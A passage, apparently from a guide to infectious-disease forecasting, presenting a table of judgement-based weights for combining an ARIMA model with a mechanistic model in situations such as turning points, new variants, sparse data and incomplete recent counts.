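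None of these studies estimates how much weight an ARIMA model should get in each situation, so the weights below are judgements based on the evidence. They assume a forecaster is combining one ARIMA model with one reasonable mechanistic model. With five or more models, the plain median is a safer starting point.

| Situation | Weight for ARIMA | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth or decline, complete data, one to two weeks ahead | half or more | ARIMA has been about as accurate as mechanistic models here and needs fewer assumptions |
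| Growth slowing or a peak expected, one week ahead | about half | the error from missing the turn is still small |
| Growth slowing or a peak expected, two to four weeks ahead | a quarter or less | the forecast levels off while admissions fall |
| New variant or intervention, with a defensible estimate of its effect | a quarter or less after the first week | past counts do not yet reflect the change |
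| New variant or intervention, effect unknown | about half, with wider intervals | the mechanistic forecast would rest on a guess |
| Three to four weeks ahead, no turning point in sight | a third to a half | a turn may come anyway, but the evidence is mixed |
| Fewer than about 20 observations, well-studied disease | a quarter to a third | the mechanistic model can borrow parameters from other studies |
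| Many zeros or very small counts | little or none | the intervals are unreliable, and a count model is a better alternative |
| Latest counts incomplete, no nowcast possible | a quarter or less if the other model uses another data source, otherwise half | an ARIMA forecast extends the false slowdown, but so may a mechanistic one |
| Mechanistic forecast missing or implausible | all | an ordinary extrapolation is better than an impossible number |
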